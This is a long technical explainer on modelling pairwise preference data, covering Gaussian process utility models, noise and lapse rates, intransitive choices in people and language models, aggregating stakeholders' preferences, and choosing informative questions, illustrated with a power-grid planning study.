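A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used one to describe what an analyst believes about a person's utility function and updated that belief with pairwise choices. The calculation has four steps.

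The first is the prior, the belief before any answers. Every outcome has an expected utility of zero, and the utilities of any set of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. How closely two utilities move together depends on how similar the outcomes are:

K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × the sum of squared differences between x and x′)

The number κ controls how quickly the utility can change from one outcome to the next. With cost measured in units of $10 million, coverage in units of ten points, and κ set to 0.2, the utilities of plans A and D, which are similar, have a correlation of 0.88, while those of A and B have a correlation of 0.48. Learning that she values A therefore raises the estimate for D more than for B. The model's only assumption about the shape of her utility function is that similar outcomes have similar utilities.

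The second step is to compute the likelihood, which Chu and Ghahramani did by multiplying the probit formula's values for all the answers. The example here uses λ = 0.5 and only the ten answers about A and B.

The third step combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, the belief after the answers. No simple formula gives the exact posterior, so Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation. They found the most probable utilities, a well-behaved problem that standard software can solve, and fitted a normal distribution around them that matches the curvature at the peak. In the example, this gives a gap between A and B of 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The implied chance of choosing A is 78 per cent rather than 80, because the prior pulls the gap slightly towards zero. The prior also keeps the estimate finite when all the answers agree.

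The final step predicts a pair she has not seen. The formula is the probit again, except that uncertainty about the utilities adds to the noise:

P(D over B) = Φ(expected gap / √(2λ² + variance of the gap))

The expected gap between D and B is 0.33, with a variance of 0.10, so the prediction is 66 per cent. Treating the gap as exactly 0.33 would have given 68 per cent. Plan D has never appeared in a question, so its prediction comes entirely from its resemblance to A and B.

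Predictions for very different outcomes need more care. The model gives a plan that costs $90 million and reaches 95 per cent a 60 per cent chance of beating B. The ten answers contain almost no information about such a plan, so its estimated utility stays close to the prior average of zero, while B's has fallen below it. The 60 per cent is therefore little evidence of support for expensive plans. The standard deviation of the gap between the two utilities is 1.26, more than three times the gap itself, and an analyst who reports the 60 per cent without that figure would mislead the company. A better solution is to include some extreme plans in the questions.

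Chu and Ghahramani set κ and λ to the values that make the observed answers most probable, averaging over all the utility functions that the prior allows. They also described a version with a separate κ for each attribute. An attribute whose κ is near zero has almost no effect on the fitted utility, so the κ values roughly indicate which attributes she pays attention to, although a few dozen answers are too few to estimate them precisely.

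Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person choosing between room temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees who liked three different temperatures, one each for exercising, working and relaxing. After 19 comparisons, the model gave no clear prediction of whether this person preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it predicted the correct preference with near certainty, although neither set of comparisons included that pair. A linear utility could not have fitted these choices. But temperature is a single attribute, and the observed points would be much farther apart for grid outcomes with four attributes.

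Benavoli and Azzimonti also criticise the normal approximation. The true posterior is skewed because an answer rules out one side of the utility gap much more firmly than the other, so they recommend drawing random samples from the true posterior instead. Computing time in the original method grows with the cube of the number of distinct outcomes, which is rarely a problem for a hundred plans. Parashar and colleagues use a faster approximation in their ethical testing because that testing may involve many more outcomes.

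All of these models place every outcome on a single scale. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops that requirement to describe people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The analyst should check whether a better model of the noise would explain a stakeholder's answers before concluding that her preferences are circular.

### Wavering between close options

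The errors in the formulas above are what Keswani and colleagues call response noise. The stakeholder has fixed utilities, and chance enters only after she has worked them out. They write the model with one error for each comparison:

choose A if u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0

where ε has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is the probit again, but without the √2, because the error belongs to the pair and not to each plan separately. Someone comparing noise levels from two studies should check which version each used.

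Response noise changes answers mostly on pairs with similar utilities, and more rarely as the gap widens. Answers to the repeated kidney questions roughly followed this pattern. An analyst who finds it in the data can keep the ordinary logistic or probit formula.

A stakeholder's mistakes are not independent when she misjudges an outcome and the error lasts across comparisons. If she has misread plan A's coverage, for example, she will undervalue A in every comparison until she notices. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this by giving each temperature one fixed error and generating 80 comparisons. A model that treated the mistakes as independent fitted the errors as though they were real preferences, and its uncertainty was too small. A model with a shared error for each temperature recovered the true curve much better. In grid data, the sign of such an error would be a session in which one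 plan does unusually badly against all the others.

### Careless answers

Carelessness works differently, because someone who clicks without reading can get even the easiest question wrong. The standard way to allow for this is a lapse rate, ℓ, the proportion of questions that she answers at random:

P(A over B) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) × F(u(A) − u(B))

F is the logistic or probit formula, and the lapse rate is halved because a random click picks the better plan half the time. With a lapse rate of 4 per cent, her chance of choosing the better plan cannot exceed 98 per cent, however large the gap.

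A lapse rate stops a single slip from distorting all the scores. Suppose two plans' scores differ by 10 on the logistic scale and a stakeholder picks the lower-scoring plan by mistake. The ordinary formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the fitting program will shrink this gap and others to make the answer more probable. With a lapse rate of 2 per cent, the probability is about 1 in 100, and the program can leave the scores nearly unchanged.

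Lapses produce a small error rate on clear pairs that stays the same as the pairs become clearer. Estimating the lapse rate requires clear pairs, because on a close pair a careless answer looks like any other. In Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, people gave their usual answer to clear pairs about 99 per cent of the time, which implies a lapse rate of about 2 per cent. The rate among all participants was probably higher, because the researchers had discarded sessions with failed attention checks. The formula assumes that careless clicks fall evenly on both sides. Modelling someone who always clicks the left-hand plan when bored requires an extra term for position.

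### Ties and indecision

When the survey lets people decline to choose, the model must include declining as a third response. McElfresh and colleagues give each response a score, add an independent error to each score, and assume that the person gives the response with the largest total. With Gumbel errors, the probability of a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three scores.

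In the simplest version, the score for choosing A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for declining is a threshold, t. With t = 1, she would decline 58 per cent of the time when the utilities are equal, 47 per cent when they differ by 1, and 12 per cent when they differ by 3. (The odds between the two definite answers are the exponential of twice the gap, so these gaps are half the size of Bradley-Terry ones.)

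People also decline for reasons other than closeness, and McElfresh and colleagues wrote a model for each of several reasons. They differ in what makes declining attractive:

- **Neither option is good enough.** The score for each plan is its own utility, and declining has a fixed score. She declines when both plans fall below it. The sign is that she declines most often between two poor plans, such as two that both leave the county hospital without backup power.
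- **Both options are too good to reject.** The score for declining rises with the utility of the worse plan, so she declines most often between two excellent plans.
- **Each option is better in some way.** The score for choosing A is its advantage on the attribute where it does worst. She declines unless one plan is better on everything, and does so even when the overall gap is large.

For completeness, McElfresh and colleagues included a model in which people decline to choose when the gap between the options is too large. They describe it as counter-intuitive, and it is hard to think of a grid stakeholder who would do this.

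If the survey has separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot decide", the analyst should not merge them. The "equally good" answers suit a model that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1956, in which the respondent states a preference only when the utility gap between two plans exceeds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. Unlike true equality, these ties are not always transitive. She may see no difference between a $50 million plan and a $52 million plan, or between the $52 million plan and a $54 million plan, and still prefer the $50 million plan to the $54 million one. A program that treats each tie as exact equality would have to give all three plans the same score. Plans marked "cannot decide" are more likely to involve conflict between attributes.

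When a survey forces a choice, people who would have declined still have to answer. McElfresh and colleagues assume that such a person either thinks again until she reaches a definite answer or picks at random. In their first study, participants who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 70 per cent of the time when forced to choose. That is roughly halfway between the 89 per cent among people who chose willingly and the 50 per cent expected from random picking, which suggests that about half of them may have thought again. This rough estimate pools 15 questions and assumes that the two groups of participants were alike.

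The same three-response models can also describe a language model's answers, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* let language models choose either patient or a coin flip.

### Noise that differs between people

Some people are steadier than others, as the repeated kidney questions showed. A model for several stakeholders can give each person her own noise level, λ(s):

P(stakeholder s chooses A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / λ(s))

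This version assumes that everyone has the same utilities. It suits a group whose members rank the plans alike but differ in how often their choices depart from that ranking. If they rank the plans differently, each person needs their own utilities as well, because shared utilities would make real disagreement look like noise.

When researchers pool answers from many online workers, they often use these noise levels to give unreliable workers less influence. This makes sense when the question has a correct answer, but it is harder to defend for ethical questions, where a stakeholder may waver because she sees merit in both sides. Giving her less influence than someone who applies one rule without hesitation is a decision about whose views count. Lapse rates are a better basis for reducing the weight of inattentive people, since errors on clear pairs are stronger evidence of inattention than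 changed answers on close ones.

### Preferences that vary from answer to answer

Keswani and colleagues distinguish response noise from preference noise, in which the utility function itself varies. Each time the stakeholder meets a pair, she weighs the attributes a little differently. On one question she puts more weight on cost, and on the next she puts more on coverage. They model this by drawing a new set of weights for every comparison from a normal distribution around her average weights, with variance σ²/d for each of the d attributes. The probability of choosing A is then

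P(A over B) = Φ(average utility gap / (σ × distance / √d))

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two outcomes. Under response noise the amount of noise is the same for every pair, but here it grows with the distance between the outcomes.

With the weights from the earlier example, two pairs of plans have the same average utility gap. In the first, the better plan reaches ten more points of the neglected areas at the same cost. In the second, it reaches 40 more points but costs about $34 million more. Under response noise, the stakeholder is equally consistent on both pairs. Preference noise is more than five times as large for the second pair, because a small shift in her weights changes the utility gap more when the plans differ more in coverage and cost. If she chose the better plan 95 per cent of the time in the first pair, she would choose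 it only 62 per cent of the time in the second.

To tell response noise from preference noise, the analyst needs repeated pairs with similar utility gaps but different amounts of trade-off. The finding that people are steadiest when almost every attribute favours the same patient is consistent with both. Such a patient has a large advantage in utility, so response noise rarely changes the answer, and wins under almost any set of weights, so preference noise rarely changes it either.

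Weights may also change more slowly, from one session to the next, as they did for many of the kidney participants. This shows up as several answers in a session shifting in the same direction, for example towards cheaper plans. A suitable model gives each session its own weights and keeps them close to the person's average. Fitting a single set of weights to all the sessions would treat these shifts as noise and overstate confidence in the average.

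The company can average out response noise by collecting more answers, which will locate the utilities more precisely. With preference noise, more answers will locate the average of a varying preference, but the stakeholder may not hold that average view on any particular day. The type of noise also affects the choice of questions, because some active selection methods cope much better with response noise than with preference noise.

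### Why noise and utility share a scale

Every formula with a noise level divides utility by it, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change any prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix one of them by convention, and different conventions express the same information. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the noise. Chu and Ghahramani fix the prior spread of the utilities at 1 and estimate the noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti divide the utilities by the noise and estimate how widely the result varies.

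The convention causes problems when scores are compared between people. Suppose one stakeholder chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and another does so 60 per cent of the time. Their logistic gaps are 1.39 and 0.41. The difference could mean that the first stakeholder cares more than three times as much, or that she cares equally but her choices are about a third as noisy. Adding the fitted scores would give her more influence in either case. A language model that always returned the same answer would have enormous gaps, even without caring about anything, and would dominate any sum that included it.

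The order of the plans and the price of coverage don't depend on the scale of the utilities. The price is found by dividing one weight by another, which cancels the noise level. If the second stakeholder's weights for coverage and cost are both a third of the first's, both women would pay $11.4 million for ten more points of coverage. The company can safely report that they agree about the trade-off and that one is more predictable. To combine their scores, it could rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, or use only their rankings.

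### Checking the fit

The most direct check is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in the fitting where the stakeholder chose the plan with the higher fitted utility. All repeats of a pair should stay together, either in the fitting or in the test, because otherwise the model can score well by reproducing an answer used to fit it. A baseline is also necessary. If a rule as simple as "choose the plan with more coverage" gets 78 per cent right, a model that gets 80 per cent adds very little.

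How consistently the stakeholder repeats her own choices limits how accurately the model can predict them. The test also needs enough answers, because with only 18 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The analyst can reduce this uncertainty by dividing all the pairs into five groups and fitting the model five times, each time holding out a different group for testing. With the 78 non-repeating pairs from three sessions of the grid study, the uncertainty falls to about 9 points.

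Accuracy does not depend on how confident a model is. A model that gives plan A a 99 per cent chance and one that gives it 80 per cent both predict A, so both are right in 8 of her 10 answers. Calibration tests whether the percentages are correct. The analyst takes all the held-out comparisons in which the model gave one option about an 80 per cent chance and counts how often that option was chosen. Out of 50, between 34 and 46 would be consistent with good calibration. With too few answers to form such groups, a useful substitute is the average logarithm of the probability given to each actual answer. For the ten answers about A and B, it is −0.50 for the 80 per cent prediction and −0.93 for the 99 per cent one, and values closer to zero are better. This average is also a sensible way to decide whether a Gaussian process or an extra noise term has improved on the weighted sum.

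A model can pass both tests and still fail on one kind of pair. To find these failures, the analyst calculates a residual for each repeated pair. This is the number of times the stakeholder chose a plan minus the number predicted, divided by the standard deviation expected from chance. The weighted sum predicts that she will choose plan A over the $45 million plan D in about 6.3 of 10 answers. If she chose it only 3 times, the residual would be about −2.2. About one residual in 20 will be above 2 or below −2 by chance alone, so the analyst should look for a pattern before changing the model.

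In this case, she might pick the cheaper plan whenever both plans reach at least 70 per cent of the neglected areas. She may think the company has met its obligation at that point, and a utility with a cut-off would describe her choices better. Large residuals on clear pairs suggest that the model needs a lapse rate, and residuals that all change sign between sessions suggest that her weights have changed. But if she usually chooses A over C, C over B and B over A, even after many repeats, no adjustment to the noise will remove the misfit, because the scores would have to satisfy A > C > B > A, which is impossible.

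## Choices that no single score can represent

Circular answers can arise even when a person or program applies a sensible-sounding rule without doubt or mistakes. Parashar and colleagues gave a language model such a rule in the prompt for their grid study. The model had to prefer the outcome with the higher priority score, which measures how well a plan serves neglected areas. If the two scores were within 0.5 of each other, it had to prefer the cheaper outcome.

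Three invented plans are enough to produce a circle:

| Plan | Priority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

Plans A and B differ by only 0.4 in priority, so the rule picks the cheaper plan, B. B and C also differ by 0.4, so it picks C over B. But A and C differ by 0.8, so it picks A over C. No utility fits these choices, because B would need a higher score than A, and C a higher score than B, which would put C above A.

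To evaluate their method, Parashar and colleagues used priority minus half of cost as a linear stand-in for the model's preferences. It scores A at −0.5, B at −0.4 and C at −0.3, so it ranks them C, B, A and gets A against C wrong. Any other score would also get at least one of the three pairs wrong. The researchers compared the stand-in with skill ratings based on the model's own choices, and the trends roughly matched. But the ratings also give each outcome a single number, so they could not have revealed a cycle. Parashar and colleagues do not report whether their data contained triples like this one.

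How often such triples occur depends on the plans. If priority scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and were unrelated to cost, one triple in 24 would form a cycle. If cost always rose with priority, as it might where neglected districts are remote, one in four would.

In a cycle of three plans, the plan that enters the comparisons last always wins. If the company compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up with B.

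The stakeholder can avoid this by using fixed bands. Suppose a priority score of at least 0.5 counts as good coverage, good coverage always beats poor coverage, and the cheaper plan wins within a band. The ranking is then B, A, C. But a plan scoring 0.51 beats a much cheaper one scoring 0.49. Alternatively, the company could keep every plan within 0.5 of the highest priority score and choose the cheapest, which is again B. Under that rule, adding a plan can change the choice even if the new plan isn't chosen. Adding one with a priority score of 1.2 and a cost of 5, for example, would rule out B, and the company would choose A.

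### Tversky's explanation

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1969. Under a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder, the chooser compares the options on the most important attribute and turns to the next one only when the difference is too small to matter. Luce's model treats such small differences as ties, and breaking those ties with a second attribute can produce a cycle of definite preferences.

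Tversky tested the idea with gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Someone might choose the larger prize when the chances are close, but the better chance when the chances are far apart. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), each person chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, with decoy questions in between. Tversky concluded that at least two of the eight people made intransitive choices, after allowing for sampling error.

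### Weak and strong transitivity

Because people waver, researchers define transitivity by how often they choose each option. Suppose a stakeholder chooses plan X over plan Y 70 per cent of the time, and Y over plan Z 80 per cent of the time. There are three common standards for how often she should choose X over Z:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** at least 50 per cent of the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** at least 70 per cent, the smaller of the two figures.
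- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** at least 80 per cent, the larger of the two.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts 90 per cent, which meets all three. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that the standard Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models always satisfy strong transitivity. The reason, according to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), is that if choices depend only on positions along one scale, and Y lies between X and Z, then X and Z are at least as far apart as either is from Y.

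A stakeholder who has a single average ranking can still fail the strong standard because of preference noise. In the earlier example of such noise, the stakeholder chose the better plan 95 per cent of the time in one pair and 62 per cent in another, although the average utility gap was the same. If Z is the worse plan in both pairs, she chooses Y over Z 95 per cent of the time but X over Z only 62 per cent. X and Y have equal average utility, so she chooses each half the time when comparing them. These choices fail the strong standard but pass the weak one. Failing the weak standard is more serious, because then no ranking of the plans agrees with her usual choices.

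### Telling a cycle from chance

Cycles are common in small data sets. Someone who flips a coin for each of three pairs will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Asking about each pair nine times and taking the majority answer doesn't lower that rate, so the analyst has to look at the size of the majorities to judge whether a cycle is due to chance.

If the stakeholder chooses B over A, C over B and A over C in 9 of 10 answers each, the cycle is unlikely to be due to chance. If a single score represented the stakeholder's preferences, at least one of those majorities would have to be a fluke, and someone with no real leaning towards the chosen plan would choose it 9 or more times out of 10 with a probability of at most about 1 per cent. For 8 or more, the maximum is about 5.5 per cent. Biologists have used similar tests to look for cycles in the choices of honey bees and grey jays.

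These percentages apply to a triple that the analyst chose in advance. Twenty plans contain 1,140 triples, so a search through all of them will probably turn up some convincing-looking cycles by chance. It is safer to look for suspicious triples in the first session and test them on answers from later sessions.

A test may find no significant cycle because there are too few answers, so that result is not evidence that the choices are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and checking whether the answers rule that out. For each triple of plans, the analyst records the share of answers that favour each step of the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A). In a cycle, the three shares are all at least 50 per cent or all at most 50 per cent. The test statistic measures how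 strongly the answers count against every possible cycle, and it must exceed 4.23 for significance at the 5 per cent level, however many plans there are.

In the earlier fitting example, the stakeholder's majorities for the three pairs were 8, 7 and 7 out of 10. Her answers form a neat ranking, but the statistic is only 3.29. About 13 answers per pair in the same proportions would have been enough to reach the cut-off. If she had chosen the better plan only 55 per cent of the time in every pair, she would have needed about 420 answers per pair. No stakeholder would answer that many, although a language model could. The cut-off is also approximate for small samples, because Toyoda's simulations used at least 100 answers per pair. The test requires the same number of answers for every pair, so it does not suit a survey that asks about most pairs only once.

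Even a real cycle has more than one possible explanation. A stakeholder might rank three options A-B-C on some days, B-C-A on others, and C-A-B on the rest. If she uses each ranking equally often, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time, although her preferences are transitive on any given day. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that, under fairly general conditions, intransitive preferences and transitive but random choice can look the same. Telling them apart then requires other data, such as the stakeholder's reasons.

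In this simple case, though, the choices can sometimes show that a stakeholder is not just switching between rankings. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the loop's three steps, so if she only switches between rankings, the shares of her choices that follow the loop at each step can add up to no more than 200 per cent. The threshold rule gives 300 per cent, and following the loop 9 times out of 10 at every step gives 270.

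### Models that allow cycles

An analyst who suspects a threshold rule can fit one directly. The rule has only two parameters, a threshold and a lapse rate, so the analyst can try a range of values for each and keep those that make the answers most probable. Pairs near the suspected threshold are the most informative. If the stakeholder takes the cheaper plan when priority differs by 0.4 and the wider-reaching one when it differs by 0.6, the threshold lies between those values.

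A decision tree can find the cut-off without the analyst proposing a rule. It predicts an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the pair. The rule in the prompt needs only one question, which is whether the priority scores differ by more than 0.5. If they do, the rule picks the plan with the higher priority; otherwise it picks the one with the lower cost. The tree must take both plans as input together, because a tree that scores each plan separately still puts them all on one scale. The analyst should also enter each answer twice, with the sides swapped the second time, so that the tree doesn't learn a false preference for the left-hand plan. With only a few dozen answers, a tree with many questions will mostly fit noise.

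Cattelan describes another approach, a two-dimensional version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each option a position on a plane rather than on a line. It is meant for cases where different aspects of the options matter most in different comparisons.

A model that allows cycles may predict choices better, but it gives the company no complete ranking. A search for the best plan, like the one Parashar and colleagues ran, needs a score to maximise. If a cycle appears again on a retest, the analyst should show the stakeholder all three plans together and ask her to choose. She may prefer one of the repaired rules, or she may decide that two small losses of coverage add up to one she won't accept.

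### Several orderings in one language model

Language models can also produce cycles without being given a threshold rule. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks, comparing cities by population and isotopes by half-life, had correct answers. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which Moral Machine character a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model compared every pair in both orders under four prompt wordings, with random letters as labels.

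For each model and task, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single ranking with independent noise, without assuming a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone curve. In nearly every case, the actual shortfall was larger than this noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

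Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. In their mixture model, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = the sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × F(u(i, k) − u(j, k))]

Here π(k) is the share of answers that come from ranking k, u(i, k) is item i's score in that ranking, F is the logistic formula, and α(k) works like the lapse rate described earlier. The mixture could contain up to five rankings. When the researchers hid all the answers about some pairs, the mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking did. The largest gains were on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

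The human Moral Machine answers split into three rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third, with the remaining 15 per cent, followed neither pattern closely. These percentages are shares of comparisons pooled from many people, so they don't show how many respondents held each view or whether some switched between them.

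Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, matched neither of the two main human patterns, and its overall ranking was almost unrelated to that of Gemma 4 31B.

The mixture results call for caution. Gemma 4 31B's Moral Machine answers also violated strong transitivity more than chance would explain, but the mixture model found only one ranking in them, so something other than multiple rankings must have caused the violations. The effective number of rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers was 4.89, close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method became less accurate at five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several rankings and that they have no independent evidence for the ones they found.

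Several rankings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. In the population task, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking put it 41st. Confusion about facts might likewise make a model's judgments of grid plans inconsistent.

### When stakeholders disagree

Pooling people's answers can create cycles even when every person is consistent. Suppose 100 stakeholders compare plans A, B and C. Forty put coverage first and rank them A, B, C. Thirty-five want moderate coverage at a moderate price and rank them B, C, A. The other 25 want to spend as little as possible but think moderate coverage is the worst use of money, so they rank them C, A, B.

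In pairwise votes, plan A beats plan B by 65 to 35, B beats plan C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers ranks the plans by their total wins (110 for B, 105 for A and 85 for C). None of the 100 people holds the resulting ranking of B, A, C. It also puts B above A, although 65 people prefer A to B.

A pooled score can hide a minority's preferences even when the choices contain no cycle. Suppose 70 customers choose the cheaper of two plans 90 per cent of the time, and 30 residents of neglected districts choose the wider-reaching plan 90 per cent of the time. Together they choose the cheaper plan in 66 per cent of answers. The pooled model shows a mild preference for the cheaper plan, although all 100 people have strong preferences and 30 of them favour the other plan.

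The company can avoid this by fitting a separate model for each stakeholder, provided that each answers enough questions. If they answer only a few each, a mixture model can group people with similar answers and estimate a ranking for each group. The analyst should record who gave each answer, since otherwise a public split between firm opposing views can look the same as one whose members each waver. With either method, the company still has to choose a plan. Averaging the separate scores would bring back the problem of differing noise levels and could hide the minority again.

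Voting rules can choose different plans from the same preferences. In the example with 100 stakeholders, the Borda rule picks B, while a rule that eliminates the plan that the fewest stakeholders rank first and then holds a run-off picks A. Whichever plan wins, a majority prefers some other plan. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, find many rules with desirable properties for automated decisions, so the company still has to choose a rule and justify its choice.

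Negotiation can change the options themselves. The company might build plan B now and commit to extending it, or build plan A and cut bills for poor households. Separate models are useful here because they can show which of these offers each group would accept. The risk is that the better-organised group gets the better deal. (Parashar and colleagues also tried writing a compromise between stakeholders into a language model's prompt.)

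### The tyranny of the majority

Noothigattu and colleagues combined the Moral Machine respondents' models by averaging their weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, most natural voting rules would then pick the same winner. The proof doesn't help a minority whose views have already shrunk in the averaging. That is the step that Feffer, Heidari and Lipton criticise in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*

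They study a population with a majority and a minority, each with a single set of weights. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and a wider angle between the two arrows means more disagreement. At 90 degrees the groups agree on half of all pairs, and at 150 degrees on a sixth. If the minority is 30 per cent of the population and everyone answers honestly, the average of everyone's arrows gives the minority's preferred choice in about 26 per cent of disputes at 90 degrees, 13 per cent at 150 degrees and 4 per cent at 170 degrees. The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and that share falls as the disagreement grows.

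Dishonest reporting makes this worse. When the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, the majority can cancel the minority's influence by tilting its reported arrow about 25 degrees away from the minority's. The average then points exactly where the majority wants, and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group would change its report on its own. At some angles, no such pair of reports exists.

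One reply is that averaging treats the minority better than a majority vote would. In a simple vote, 70 per cent of people win every dispute with the other 30 per cent, even if everyone is honest. Taking the median of each weight gives the same result in this two-group case. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that an averaged model represents everyone.

Feffer and colleagues also consider drawing one person at random and using that person's weights. This gives the minority 30 per cent of the influence on average and removes any reason to lie. But a single draw may hand every decision to someone with unusual views, and few people would accept that for a power grid.

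Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, answer the objection by keeping the models separate and letting them vote on a series of decisions, using rules that give a group with 30 per cent of the voters about 30 per cent of the decisions. One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, counts each decision against the people who supported it and favours those with the least counted against them so far. If 70 people always want one thing and 30 always want another, the 30 get their way in three of the first ten decisions.

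Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data, with one model per country as a voter. Voting spread satisfaction much more evenly than a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country, except where the countries already agreed. They call this preliminary evidence. Their measure counts how many decisions each voter approves of, so a minority could win three minor decisions and lose the one it cares about most.

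Proportional rules also need a series of decisions. A company that approves dozens of small generators a year could use them, but one that must choose a single plan could not. For a single decision, Chandak and colleagues mention an idea from moral philosophy, an imaginary parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its support and the members bargain. Feffer and colleagues prefer actual discussion among the people affected, because no formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself.

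Giving groups influence in proportion to their size is also an ethical choice. Residents who have lacked reliable electricity for thirty years may deserve more say than their numbers would give them, and a group that wants to deny a district electricity out of prejudice may deserve no say.

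## Choosing which pairs to ask about

In the grid study, each stakeholder can compare 78 new pairs, out of the 4,950 possible pairs of a hundred plans. Picking the 78 at random is simple but wastes answers. If cost and coverage are unrelated, half of all random pairs include one plan that is both cheaper and has better coverage, and almost any stakeholder would choose it. Many of the other pairs offer a trade-off so good or so bad that the stakeholder's answer is just as predictable.

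Using earlier answers to choose the next pair can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much ten more points of coverage are worth to a stakeholder, and knows only that the value is between zero and $32 million. Each question offers the stakeholder the ten points at some price. If the analyst always asks about the middle of the remaining range, starting at $16 million, five answers narrow the range to a width of $1 million. With random prices, the remaining range would still average about $9 million after five answers, and it would take 62 answers to bring the average down to $1 million.

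This halving method works only if every answer is right, and a usable method has to allow for mistakes. On the controversial kidney pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 14 per cent of the time. A stakeholder who made mistakes at that rate here would get all five answers right less than half the time, and a mistake on the first question would permanently rule out the correct half.

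### Information gain

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the utility function. The score uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. If the chance of choosing the first plan is p, the entropy in bits is

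h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50 per cent chance gives 1 bit, a 90 per cent chance gives 0.47 bits, and certainty gives zero. After some answers, many utility functions are still plausible, and each predicts some chance that the stakeholder will choose the first plan. The information gain is

h(average prediction) − average of h(each prediction)

Suppose that every plausible utility function gives each of two grid plans a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The average prediction is then also 50 per cent, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate prediction has an entropy of 1 bit too. The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The analyst would learn nothing from asking about this pair, because either answer is equally likely whichever function is right.

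For another pair, half the plausible functions predict 90 per cent and half predict 10 per cent. The average is again 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each function's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is about 0.53 bits, because the answer will strongly favour one half of the functions over the other.

The Gaussian process fitted earlier to ten answers about plans A and B is a more realistic example. Asking about A and B an eleventh time would provide about 0.06 bits of information. Comparing B with the plan that costs $90 million and reaches 95 per cent would provide about 0.48 bits, because the ten answers contain little information about such an expensive plan. A program can draw a large pool of candidate pairs, calculate the gain for each and ask about the pair with the highest. Finding the best set of questions in advance is computationally intractable,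 so BALD chooses one at a time.

A simpler rule is to ask about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Houlsby and colleagues explain why this fails when answers are noisy. The rule doesn't distinguish a pair the model has little information about from one on which the stakeholder will always waver, so it can keep choosing near-ties. Without noise, the two rules are equivalent.

In their tests, BALD beat random selection and on average needed fewer answers than the other active methods. The preference questions were converted from three numerical data sets, so no people answered them. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard in preference learning and cites evidence that it produces easier questions than an older method, volume removal. But a formula that underestimates how much people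 waver on close pairs will overestimate how much information those pairs provide. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) tries to correct this by looking for informative pairs that people can also answer confidently.

### Learning everything or finding the best plan

BALD selects questions to estimate the whole utility function. This is the right aim if the company wants to publish how its stakeholders trade coverage against cost, or to predict their choices about any plan that might come up. If the company only wants to find the plan a stakeholder likes best, many of these questions will be irrelevant. Asking about the $90 million plan is informative about the utility function, but the answer is of little use to a company that could never afford that plan.

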